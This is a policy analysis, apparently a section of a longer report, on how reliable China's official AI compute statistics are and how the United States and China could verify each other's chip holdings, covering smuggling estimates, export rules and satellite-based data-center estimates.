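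A statute would be a more secure basis for a registry. It would have to name the agency in charge, set a reporting threshold in chips or computing speed, cover sites abroad and major customers, and set penalties for false reports. Congress would also have to decide whether the president could show the registry to China. Under the Defense Production Act, if a company asks for confidential treatment, officials can't disclose its information unless the president finds that withholding it would harm the national defense. Without a new law, even if Washington had a complete list of American clusters, it could still need that finding, or each company's consent, before sharing the list with Beijing.

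## How reliable are China's official compute figures?

The Chinese government publishes a national total for AI compute several times a year. The US government publishes none, partly because private owners measure their compute by different standards, as The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) noted. China's total at the end of 2025 was 1.59 million PFLOPS, or roughly 1.6 million H100-equivalents. That is probably about right, since independent counts of chips in China range from about 1 million to 1.8 million, depending on which chips they include. Comparing totals over time is a poor way to measure growth, though, because officials apparently changed the unit in early 2025 and may have widened the count later that year.

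### A change of unit

The National Data Administration's survey report, *全国数据资源调查报告* (2025), put China's total compute at 280 EFLOPS at the end of 2024, of which 90 EFLOPS (32%) was AI compute. Three months later MIIT reported 748 EFLOPS, according to People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *Intelligent Computing Leadership, Computing Power Network Collaboration, and Green, Low-Carbon Development* (2025), a larger increase than chips installed in one quarter could explain.

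A change in number format probably explains the jump. The National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告* (2025) gives the 280 EFLOPS total in FP32, a 32-bit format. *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), from MIIT's research academy CAICT, gives the ministry's mid-2025 total in FP16, a 16-bit format. AI chips run much faster in FP16. An H100 does about 67 trillion FP32 operations per second, roughly a fifteenth of its FP16 speed, so the change could account for an eightfold jump.

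For a while, officials seem to have used both units at once. The newspaper that reported 748 EFLOPS said this was 35% of the country's computing power. That implies a total of about 2,100 EFLOPS, more than seven times the figure for three months earlier. MIIT's 2023 action plan had set the same 35% share as the target for 2025. Officials may have calculated the share in the old unit and the amount in the new one.

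According to the same article, the eight regional hubs had 215.5 EFLOPS in total, 80.8% of it for AI. That is 174 EFLOPS of AI compute, almost twice what the whole country supposedly had at the end of 2024. The hubs' total seems to be in the old unit, since the total three months earlier was 175 EFLOPS. If so, officials must also have changed what they counted as AI compute.

### The series since March 2025

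The later figures fit together much better. MIIT's total for June 2025 was 788 EFLOPS (Gu, 2025, *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top*). The National Data Administration's figure for December was 1,590 EFLOPS in FP16, according to Xinhua. MIIT's figure for March 2026 was 1,882 EFLOPS (Xinhua Daily Telegraph, 2026, *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS*). Xinhua (2026) reported 2,185 EFLOPS for June 2026, up 177% in a year, which is consistent with MIIT's total of 788 for June 2025.

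The latest figure is 2,592 EFLOPS for the end of September 2026. An official at a research center under MIIT announced it in November, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing expected to top 90 pct of total computing capacity* (2026). He said capacity had grown 146% in a year, so the total in September 2025 must have been about 1,054 EFLOPS.

| End of | AI compute (EFLOPS) | Rise over the quarter |
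|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 748 | |
| June 2025 | 788 | 40 |
| September 2025 | about 1,054 | 266 |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 536 |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 292 |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 303 |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 407 |

### Why did the total double in six months?

The official total rose from 788 EFLOPS in June 2025, as reported by MIIT, to 1,590 EFLOPS in December, as reported by the National Data Administration. Some of the rise could come from a difference in how the two agencies count, but their figures usually agree. The head of the National Data Administration put the total at 780 EFLOPS in August 2025, close to MIIT's June figure, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (2025). Both agencies reported 1,880 EFLOPS for March 2026.

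They may have differed slightly in July 2026. *China plans to quadruple computing power for AI* (2026) reports a National Data Administration figure of about 2,450 EFLOPS for that month, while a straight line between the June and September figures would give about 2,320, or 5% less. A 5% gap explains very little of a doubling. The total also rose by 79% between September 2025 and March 2026, a comparison that doesn't use the December figure.

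Wider coverage is a more plausible explanation. If the joint national survey of spring 2025 found unrecorded data centers, officials would probably have added them to the total in the second half of the year, when MIIT was also connecting its first provincial platforms. The total rose nearly twice as much in the last quarter as in the quarter before or after, which is what you would expect from a one-time addition.

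The number of standard racks in use also rose quickly, from 10.85 million in June to 13.73 million in December, after rising by only about 0.4 million in the second quarter. That doesn't show how much of the increase was new construction, because existing buildings counted for the first time also add racks.

Some of the growth was certainly real. Alibaba's investments rose from 86 billion to 126 billion yuan in the fiscal year ending in March 2026, and most of the increase went to cloud computing and data centers, according to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. But the official total grew faster than this spending. Gu reported that the market research company IDC and the server maker Inspur put China's AI compute at 725 EFLOPS for 2024, up 74% in a year. By their estimate, China added about 310 EFLOPS that year. If the official total for the end of 2025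 is right, China added about 865 EFLOPS in 2025, nearly three times as much, while Alibaba's investments rose by less than half. Cheaper chips could explain part of the difference. IDC and Inspur had forecast 1,037 EFLOPS for 2025, about a third less than officials reported.

### Counting the chips instead

Analysts can also estimate the total from chip sales, without relying on Chinese government statistics. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese customers have 5% of world compute, which works out to about 1 million H100-equivalents. The estimate covers only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips and excludes smuggled ones.

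ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (2026) also counts smuggled chips and the smaller Chinese brands. Its three estimates for chips inside China total about 1.8 million H100-equivalents.

| Chips inside China | Estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |

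The low ends of the ranges add up to 1.15 million and the high ends to 3 million. The real uncertainty is a little narrower, since all three estimates are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction. Most of the uncertainty comes from smuggling, because analysts have to infer the number of smuggled chips from scattered reports and court cases. ChinaTalk's full estimate of 2.8 million includes about 1 million that Chinese companies rent abroad, which a count of chips on Chinese territory should leave out.

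ChinaTalk, like Epoch AI, converts chips by their 8-bit speed, whereas the official figures use FP16. Most of these chips gain about as much speed as the H100 does when they switch to 8-bit numbers, which reduces the effect of the mismatch.

The official 1.59 million falls between the two counts. Adding ChinaTalk's figures for smuggled chips and the smaller Chinese brands to Epoch AI's million gives about 1.65 million, which is closer to the official figure than either count. But an error in Epoch AI's data would affect both counts, because ChinaTalk took its figures for Huawei chips and most legal imports from Epoch AI.

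It is also unclear whether owners of smuggled chips report them to the Chinese government. If they all do, the official total is about 12% lower than ChinaTalk's count. If none do, the comparable count is about 1.36 million, and the official total is 17% higher. So the comparison can't show whether officials overcount or undercount. The comparison makes a threefold inflation very unlikely, but local officials could have padded their figures by a fifth without anyone noticing. Sales figures also don't show where the chips are or whether they still work, and ChinaTalk doesn't subtract chips that have burned out.

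The same estimates cast some doubt on the doubling in late 2025. A rise of 800 EFLOPS requires about 800,000 H100-equivalents of new hardware. Even on the generous assumption that half of all the Chinese-made chips in ChinaTalk's count and every chip smuggled in 2025 (312,000 by its estimate) went into service in those six months, the total would be about 764,000. The high ends of the ranges would cover the whole rise, and companies may have installed chips they had bought earlier. Still, part of the increase was probably older hardware that officials counted for the first time.

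### What the peak figure leaves out

Because the official total adds up peak speeds, it includes a good deal of capacity that does little or no work. CAICT's 2025 report found that AI clusters generally achieve a low share of their peak speed, and that 40–50% counts as fairly good. At that rate, a cluster rated at 10,000 PFLOPS delivers 4,000 to 5,000. American clusters also fall well short of their peak.

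Idle chips are a separate problem. CAICT found that use varies widely between centers and singled out those led by local governments or state-owned companies as needing improvement. Racks nationwide were 71.4% full in mid-2026, according to Digital China Summit (2026). But that figure covers all computing facilities, not only those for AI, and a chip in an occupied rack can still be idle.

The national total also combines chips that can't easily work together. It includes a pool of 1,024 Chinese-made chips, 304 of one generation and 720 of another, that China Mobile's Shandong branch uses to answer users' requests. CAICT considers a cluster of 10,000 high-end chips necessary to train a large model from scratch. China had 52 facilities with more than 10,000 AI chips in both June and September 2026, although the national total grew by 19% in between. The new compute may have gone to smaller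 sites or into existing clusters, or officials may not have updated the number of facilities.

Old chips count toward the total at full speed until someone removes them. The total may also include chips that aren't running yet. CAICT's list of city totals gives Shanghai 100 EFLOPS and Beijing 33, but its figure for Shenzhen, 62 EFLOPS, covers centers "built and under construction". In the national reports, officials describe the racks as in use but don't clearly say the same of the compute.

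The peak figure is too low for some chips. Nvidia's H20, which it designed for the Chinese market, counts as only 0.15 of an H100. ChinaTalk argues that it may be better than an H100 at answering users' requests because it has so much memory bandwidth. China bought about 1.5 million H20s. For Chinese-made chips, the peak figure may be too high, since few outsiders have tested whether they reach their rated speeds.

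### The record of Chinese statistics

Most research on the reliability of Chinese statistics concerns gross domestic product (GDP). In *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts*, Chen, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) argued that local governments skew their figures because Beijing rewards them for meeting growth targets. The National Bureau of Statistics knows this and has adjusted the local figures by an average of about 5% of GDP since the mid-2000s. Chen and colleagues checked the adjusted figures against value-added tax records and concluded that the adjustments after 2008 were too small, so official figures overstated growth by nearly 2 percentage points a year.

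Satellite images of lights at night provide another test of official GDP, since brighter areas tend to be richer. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) compared the two in many countries and estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by as much as 35%. But *China's GDP Growth May Be Understated* (Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin, 2017) also used lights and found that China may have been growing faster than its government reported. Economists have decades of GDP data and still disagree about the direction of the error, so nobody should be confident about the error in a compute series that is less than two years old.

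Local fraud, at least, is well documented. In January 2017 the governor of Liaoning, a northeastern province, admitted that local governments there had faked their fiscal figures for several years. A year later Inner Mongolia cut its reported industrial output for 2016 by about 40%. Inner Mongolia is now one of the main places where China builds data centers. Its capital, Hohhot, has more than 125,000 PFLOPS of compute, 96% of it for AI, which Lian (2026) described in the statistics bureau's own newspaper as a leap from starting out to leading the field. The city wants to become the "world's compute valley".

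Officials have a similar reason to exaggerate compute. MIIT has set a national target of 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030, according to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026), and CAICT has compared the provinces' computing power in its *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index*. The target and the comparisons are evidence of a motive, but they don't show that officials have inflated the figures.

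The government has also tried to stop the fraud. It issued rules in 2018 for inspecting local governments for fake statistics, and the statistics bureau took over calculating provincial GDP in 2019. The legislature strengthened the statistics law in 2024. These measures could be a sign that Beijing wants accurate numbers, or that it still wasn't getting them.

Errors can also come from poor coverage. In 2015 China raised its figures for past coal use by up to 17% a year, as Buckley (2015) reported in The New York Times' *China Burns Much More Coal Than Reported, Complicating Climate Talks*. A national economic census had found coal use by small companies and factories that earlier surveys had missed. The correction made China's emissions look worse just before the Paris climate conference, and a government trying to deceive would be unlikely to publish it then. Something very similar may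 have happened to the compute total in 2025, when a large upward jump came just after a broad survey.

Another defense of the figures is that planners depend on them. If Beijing wants to send work to idle chips or build power lines to a data center, a false number will soon cause trouble. This is a good reason to trust the national platform's records of individual sites, especially where it reads the load directly. The argument is weaker for the national total, because the platform could schedule only 7% of that compute at the end of 2025, so planners would not discover missing chips elsewhere by sending them work.

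The checks on reported figures are fairly light. The National Data Administration's *全国数据资源统计调查制度* (2025) governs one of the surveys that ask companies about their computing capacity. Companies are legally required to answer truthfully, provincial officials review the answers, and anyone who compiles them must compare each figure with earlier ones and question large changes. The section on quality control doesn't mention site visits. The comparison would catch less padding than usual when the national total doubles in six months, because large changes are then normal. According to a footnote, the published report on the 2024 survey takes its total for national computing power from the website of a government-backed conference, not from the survey answers.

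### Why a treaty would reverse the incentives

Chinese officials usually benefit from reporting larger figures at home. Under an agreement that limited compute, however, every chip Beijing declared would count against its limit, so it would gain by leaving some out. Evidence that local officials exaggerate GDP therefore can't show whether the central government would understate its compute to a rival. If the agreement instead set each country's limit as a share of its starting total, both governments would have a reason to exaggerate their first declaration.

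After announcing 2,592 EFLOPS, Beijing could hardly declare 1,500 without an explanation. But it could honestly declare a much smaller number by going back to counting in FP32. An agreement would therefore need to fix the number format, and also specify whether chips count when a company buys them, installs them or switches them on. Even then, the published figures would help check only the total. Beijing could still hide a military cluster that those figures may never have included.

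Past exaggeration could also make an honest declaration look like cheating. Suppose a city has told Beijing that its new center holds 10,000 chips, but it installed only 7,000. Beijing copies the number into its declaration, and inspectors find 3,000 fewer chips than declared. American officials could not easily tell whether the missing chips never existed or had been moved to a secret site. Beijing could avoid much of this problem by auditing its larger sites before declaring them, starting with the centers that local governments built.

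## How have US sanctions made Chinese compute harder to count?

US sanctions give the owners of Chinese compute reasons to keep quiet about it. An organization that publicizes a powerful machine may end up on a US blacklist and lose its foreign suppliers. A company that admits to holding smuggled chips also helps prosecutors find whoever sold them. Since about 2021, Chinese laboratories have kept most of their fastest supercomputers out of the main international ranking. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the number of smuggled AI chips at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. A complete declaration by Beijing would include those chips and therefore document violations of US law.

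### The supercomputers that left the ranking

The TOP500 list ranks the world's most powerful supercomputers every June and November by their speed on Linpack, a standard test that uses 64-bit numbers (FP64). Taking part is voluntary, and operators run the test themselves and send in the results.

Chinese machines led the TOP500 list of supercomputers from 2013 to 2017, first Tianhe-2A and then Sunway TaihuLight. US trade restrictions kept engineers from using the Intel processors they had planned for Tianhe-2A, so they used a Chinese accelerator instead. In April 2021 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security put seven Chinese supercomputing organizations on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to them, saying they had helped build supercomputers for the Chinese military. The seven included the national supercomputing centers in Shenzhen and in Wuxi, which developed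 TaihuLight, according to ITPro's *US limits exports to Chinese supercomputing entities*.

By then two new Chinese machines had probably passed 1 EFLOPS at FP64, which no machine on the TOP500 list had reached. *Why Did China Keep Its Exascale Supercomputers Quiet?* (2021), a report from the trade site The Next Platform, relied on a single anonymous source, who said that operators ran Linpack on both in March 2021, a month before the US listings. According to the source, the Sunway OceanLight system in Wuxi sustained 1.05 EFLOPS, and Tianhe-3 did about as well. Neither has ever appeared in the TOP500.

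In 2022 a Chinese scientist said that submissions to the TOP500 supercomputer ranking had "halted indefinitely" because of trade frictions, according to South China Morning Post's *China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*. The newspaper also quoted a Global Times commentary warning that companies that excelled in the ranking "may be blacklisted by the US". Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the TOP500, said Chinese researchers told him they weren't permitted to submit, according to Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth*, so the decision may have come from above the laboratories. The Next Platform suggested another motive, that a leak let China claim to be first without publishing a score that the American machine Frontier was about to beat.

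Sources give different dates for China's withdrawal from the TOP500 list, probably because it happened in stages. Tom's Hardware says China stopped submitting its fastest systems around 2021, but in mid-2022 China still had 173 machines on the list, more than any other country. A Reuters story carried by The Standard, *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026), says Chinese submissions ended in 2023. Older machines drop off the list as faster ones enter, and Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports that by November 2026 China had only 18 systems on it, against 163 for the United States. Chinese laboratories surely still have many supercomputers that are not on the list.

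Scientists still wanted credit for their results, so they published some details in research papers. *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* (2021) describes using the new Sunway machine to simulate a task that Google had run on a quantum computer. The simulation took 304 seconds and reached 1.2 EFLOPS at FP32, or 4.4 EFLOPS when some of the arithmetic used FP16. Researchers from Alibaba, Tsinghua University and other institutions later described running an AI model called BaGuaLu on more than 37 million of OceanLight's cores, according to Slashdot's *How China Built an Exascale Supercomputer Out of Old 14nm Tech*.

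Papers like these are a poor substitute for a ranking entry. They show how fast one program ran, which sets a minimum but no maximum for the machine's size, and they don't use Linpack's number format. China's own list of its 100 fastest supercomputers also leaves out the largest machines, according to insideHPC's *Trying to Read China's New Top 100 Supercomputing List* (2025).

In June 2026 China returned to the top of the ranking with LineShine, a previously unlisted machine in Shenzhen that reached 2.198 EFLOPS and kept first place in November. The Shenzhen center had already been on the Entity List for five years, and the processors are a Chinese design, so publicity could do it relatively little harm. The disclosure was still selective. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) lists the machine's cores, memory, power draw and speed in four number formats, but notes that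 the processor's manufacturer and fabrication process were undisclosed. Some analysts think Huawei designed the processor.

LineShine's peak is about 11 EFLOPS at FP16, or 0.4% of the AI compute that Chinese officials reported for September 2026, so supercomputers missing from the ranking make little difference to the national total. Sanctions also aren't the only reason systems are missing, since most of the big American cloud companies don't enter their AI systems. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California told Reuters that LineShine "would not crack the top five" if they did.

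### Smuggled Nvidia chips

The number of smuggled AI chips matters far more to the total. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and buyers there have turned to smugglers. In April 2026, Epoch AI published an estimate of this trade. Every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate sales channel and then reach a user in China, so Epoch AI estimated the flow at both ends.

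The first estimate, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, is the total alleged in indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025. Two cases make up about 90% of it. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware through a front company. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. The US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation of the company, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026).

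Epoch AI scaled down the total from these allegations, because some may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China. It then scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption was that about a quarter of the smuggling had been detected, with a range of 10% to 80%. It chose the central figure partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

The second estimate multiplies the number of chip dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each selling roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and added about a fifth for buyers who arrange their own imports.

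| Epoch AI's estimate, through 2025 | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| From diverted chips | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| From sales inside China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The two results overlap, but they rely partly on the same press investigations, so the overlap is weaker confirmation than it seems. The combined median is almost 50% larger than ChinaTalk's 452,000. Epoch AI counts more chips (466,000 against 378,000) and estimates that more of them were newer, faster models.

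The owners of these chips could narrow the range by declaring them, but they have little reason to. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s. The buyer was a Chinese appliance company, according to Epoch AI, and the order was so large that Nvidia required an on-site inspection. A buyer that got past that inspection would not want to invite another by declaring its chips.

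AI developers have the same reason to be vague about training. CNAS found only two models trained on Chinese chips among those it counted as developed exclusively in China by 2025. The others were presumably trained on foreign chips, which could have been imported legally or smuggled. If a developer doesn't say which, outsiders can infer from the finished model that the developer had a lot of compute, but not whether anyone has already counted that compute.

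### Huawei's suppliers

Secrecy also affects the count of Chinese-made chips. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, has been on the Entity List since 2019. Its Ascend chips need high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data, and Chinese factories make too little of it. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip in 2025, found processor parts made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. Epoch AI concluded in a separate report that Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of both.

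Huawei has a strong reason to hide how much of this stock is left and how it gets more, because that information would help American officials cut off the source. Epoch AI therefore estimated Huawei's 2026 output from the company's likely memory supply.

| Memory source | Ascend chips it could supply in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chinese-made memory of a slower type | 750,000 |
| Stockpiled Samsung memory and memory smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
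| Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

Total output is 1.5 million chips, or about 880,000 H100-equivalents. About a third of the chips depend on foreign memory whose quantity outsiders can only guess. If Huawei's stockpile and its 2025 smuggling were half as large as Epoch AI estimates, output would be more than 200,000 chips lower.

### The rule of November 2026

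US rules generally allowed Chinese companies to rent chips abroad until November 19, 2026, so the companies had less to hide. A BIS rule that took effect that day requires exporters to get a license before supplying advanced chips to any data center in the world if they know it will provide "significant" compute to companies that have their headquarters or a parent company in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits it works with. That is about 760 H100s. The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

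The new rule should give the US government better records, since operators will file license applications and exporters must report sales under the exception. ChinaTalk had argued that Washington could not know how Chinese companies were using American compute unless providers had to identify their customers. But the rule also gives Chinese tenants a reason to hide who they are, for example by renting through a company registered elsewhere. Chinese companies rent roughly 1 million H100-equivalents abroad, much of which was legal when they rented it and may now become as hard to trace as the smuggled chips.

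Data centers that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster says the rule makes "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier arrangements of this kind, so an operator that applies for a license could be reporting its own past violations to the agency that enforces the law.

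BIS (2026) said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Two months earlier, Treasury Secretary Bessent had called for more transparency between the two countries.

### Why some companies publish anyway

Some Chinese companies still disclose details of their AI chips and computing systems despite fear of sanctions. Huawei has published roadmaps for its AI chips since 2025. At an engineering conference in 2026, it announced plans to double performance in each of the next two generations, up to the Ascend 970 in late 2028, and to begin stacking processor layers in its AI chips by 2030. The AI developer DeepSeek has said it uses Ascend chips. In November 2026, China Telecom entered a cloud system in the TOP500 and named the Chinese makers of its processors and accelerators, Hygon and MetaX, according to ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим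 китайским сюрпризом* (2026).

Huawei needs customers to plan their purchases around its chips, and it has been under sanctions for seven years, so one more announcement adds little risk. National pride is another motive. People's Daily Online's *LineShine's repeat TOP500 win highlights China's homegrown tech strength* (2026) treated the ranking as proof of Chinese success, four years after Global Times called a good showing dangerous. Addison Snell, who runs a supercomputing research firm, told Reuters that he was surprised by China's wish for recognition but not by LineShine's speed.

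These announcements all advertise Chinese technology, and nobody announces smuggled Nvidia servers. A count of China's compute based on public announcements would therefore overestimate the Chinese-made share and underestimate the total. Even the companies that publish tend to give speeds and launch dates but not how many chips they made or who supplied the parts.

### Can Beijing see the smuggled chips?

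Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, so owners don't have to hide them from Chinese police. Importers may not be hiding them from Chinese customs either. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. If smuggling does explain the gap, the smugglers concealed the cargo when it left Malaysia and declared it as servers when it reached China.

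Chinese authorities may also learn about the chips after they are installed. Xiamen's daily chip lists should include them, and officials can work out the foreign share of a company's chips from its answers to the 2025 national survey.

Government purchasing records also list some of the chips. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit research group, found in these records that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Sellers had bundled the chips into much larger contracts and used companies without the usual credentials. The number is tiny, but most of the buyers had ties to the government or the defense industry, and American researchers could read the records.

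Still, owners may underreport. A company might worry that its answers would leak, or that officials who want it to buy Chinese chips would disapprove. Beijing, for example, restricted imports of Nvidia's H20 even after Washington had allowed its sale again. The official total may also be a sign of underreporting. ChinaTalk's count of chips inside China rises to about 2 million H100-equivalents if its smuggling figure is replaced with Epoch AI's higher one. That is roughly 400,000 more than officials reported for the end of 2025. Officials may have missed most of the smuggled chips, but the estimates are too uncertain to show it.

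So Beijing probably knows about many of these chips without having a reliable count. It could improve the count by promising companies that their answers would stay inside the government, but it could not make that promise if it planned to share the list with Washington.

### Declaring chips that shouldn't be there

If Beijing agreed to declare the number and model of chips at every large site, an entry reading "20,000 Nvidia B200s" would be close to an admission of smuggling, because US rules keep the B200 out of China. If the declaration included serial numbers, prosecutors could ask Nvidia who first bought each server and use that to trace the smugglers. Even if American courts never reach the Chinese owner, they can reach suppliers. In October 2026 federal agents arrested a California company owner accused of helping to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers to China, according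 to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. BIS could also put the Chinese owners on the Entity List.

If Beijing left out the smuggled chips, its declaration would understate China's compute, possibly by a third. The low end of Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled compute, 290,000 H100-equivalents, is many times larger than the clusters of thousands of chips that Baker and colleagues want a verification system to catch. American negotiators would read the same estimates and expect the declaration to include the chips. If it didn't, they couldn't easily tell whether Beijing was protecting smugglers or keeping a secret reserve for training AI.

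One solution is an amnesty, in which the United States would promise not to seize declared chips, blacklist their owners or prosecute their suppliers. The obvious objection is that this would reward smuggling and encourage buyers to bring in more chips before the deadline. Limiting the amnesty to chips that arrived before the talks began would remove that incentive, but owners would then have to prove when their chips arrived, using the smugglers' paperwork. The 90-day window in the November rule also invites operators to come forward, but it offers them a chance at a license without promising forgiveness.

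Beijing could also declare capacity without origin, listing each site with its total speed in an agreed number format and leaving out the chips' makers, models and serial numbers. Baker and colleagues' scheme would allow this, since it doesn't require a list of every chip. The TOP500 organizers have already ranked LineShine in a similar way, using a measured speed for the whole machine without knowing who made its processors. Inspectors could measure a data center's speed by running an agreed test while the servers stayed covered, although an operator could hide capacity by running the test on only some of the chips.

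The larger problem is that undeclared chips would be harder to find if China declared only its total capacity. American officials would want to compare the declaration with Nvidia's sales, known smuggling cases and estimates of Huawei's output, and for that they need a breakdown by chip type. With only a total, they could not check each source of supply. If the total were 400,000 H100-equivalents below their own estimate, they would not know whether Beijing had hidden smuggled Nvidia chips or Huawei had made fewer chips than they thought.

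## What can each side check about the other without permission?

If Beijing left its smuggled chips out of a declaration, Washington would have to find them with its own evidence. Both governments can already use satellite images, permits, customs data, company filings, leaks and spies. An outsider can usually learn more about a large American site than a Chinese one, sometimes down to the number and model of its chips. But outsiders rarely learn who uses the chips in either country. The United States also has so much compute that the chips missing from the American record could outnumber all of China's.

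### Huawei's data center from above

Huawei runs one of China's largest AI data centers, in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, a study for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the site's compute mainly from satellite images.

Satellites can't photograph chips through a roof, but they can photograph cooling equipment, which usually sits on the roof or beside the building. Because chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units, noted their type and size, and calculated how much computing equipment they could cool. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. Cottier and Bye left out one zone because its roofs had so few cooling towers that the buildings probably don't hold powerful AI chips. The other two zones had four finished buildings with enough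 cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Three seemed to be running, judging from signs such as water vapor above a cooling tower and the colored blur of moving fans.

Converting megawatts into chips took more assumptions. Cottier and Bye used Epoch AI's sales estimates and assumed that Huawei filled each building with the chips it had been selling four months earlier. Epoch AI's public database entry for the site, *Huawei Horinger*, also reduces the power figure by about a quarter, because companies reportedly occupy only 76% of the racks in the area. On these assumptions, the three working buildings would hold about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. Together these amount to 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

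The cooling count doesn't depend on Chinese sources, but the speed of the 910C and the evidence that the site has servers for large AI models both come from Huawei. The range is also wide. American officials could use the study to challenge a declaration that left Horinger out or gave it 10,000 H100-equivalents, but not one that gave it 50,000 or 130,000.

### An American site on paper

The world's largest AI data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has about 14 times as much compute as Horinger. It belongs to SpaceX, which owns xAI. To prepare to sell shares to the public, SpaceX had to file a description of its business, and the filing listed the chips. The first two clusters had about 110,000 Nvidia chips each, and an expansion would add at least 220,000. Each chip has about as much compute as 2.5 H100s, so with the expansion the total would equal about 1.1 million H100s. Investors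 can sue over false statements in such a filing, so SpaceX had a strong reason to get the numbers right.

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* checks the filing against satellite and drone images. In June 2026 the site had enough cooling for about 850 megawatts, close to what the chips in the filing would need.

| | Huawei Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute (H100-equivalents) | 81,000 | 1,112,000 |
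| Power for computing equipment | 170 MW | 946 MW |
| Main evidence for the chips | Cooling units and Huawei's estimated sales | SpaceX's filing, checked against images |
| Named users | None | Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceX |

There are also records of the site's power supply. Colossus 2 runs on gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi. The civil rights group NAACP and two environmental law groups believed there were 33 turbines when they sued over them in April 2026. The state regulator then confirmed 46. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* counts 59 in satellite images taken in mid-May. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that photographs from a plane showed 35 turbines at the older Colossus site nearby when xAI had permits for 15. The company began removing the extra ones after complaints.

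The regulator's records therefore lagged behind what was on the ground, but local opponents had the means and the motive to correct them. Chinese residents could hardly hire a plane to photograph Horinger. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, a SemiAnalysis study (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), describes Chinese builders as largely free of public protests. That speeds up construction, but it also leaves foreign analysts with fewer records of lawsuits and hearings to read.

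### What images and permits miss

Satellite images are better for measuring a known data center than for finding a new one. The Federation of American Scientists says they are poorly suited to identifying data centers from scratch, because the buildings can look like any other large industrial hall. Epoch AI found a group of Amazon data centers in Mississippi by starting from a New York Times report, searching the county for freshly cleared land, and recognizing the buildings from their resemblance to an Amazon site in Indiana.

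A site that nobody has written about is much harder to find. In 2026 the Chinese AI company Z.ai powered up a 1-gigawatt data center with several times Horinger's capacity, but the source for Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* didn't disclose its location. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data center hubs and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. They may have missed Z.ai's site, or it may be mostly empty. Tom's Hardware thinks a chip shortage is the more likely explanation, because China can build a 1-gigawatt shell much faster than it can make the chips to fill it.

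Analysts can misjudge even a known building. Amazon's standard design can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI once mistook one type of cooling equipment for another at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and estimated its power at 1.5 gigawatts, which is impossible for a building of that size. Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

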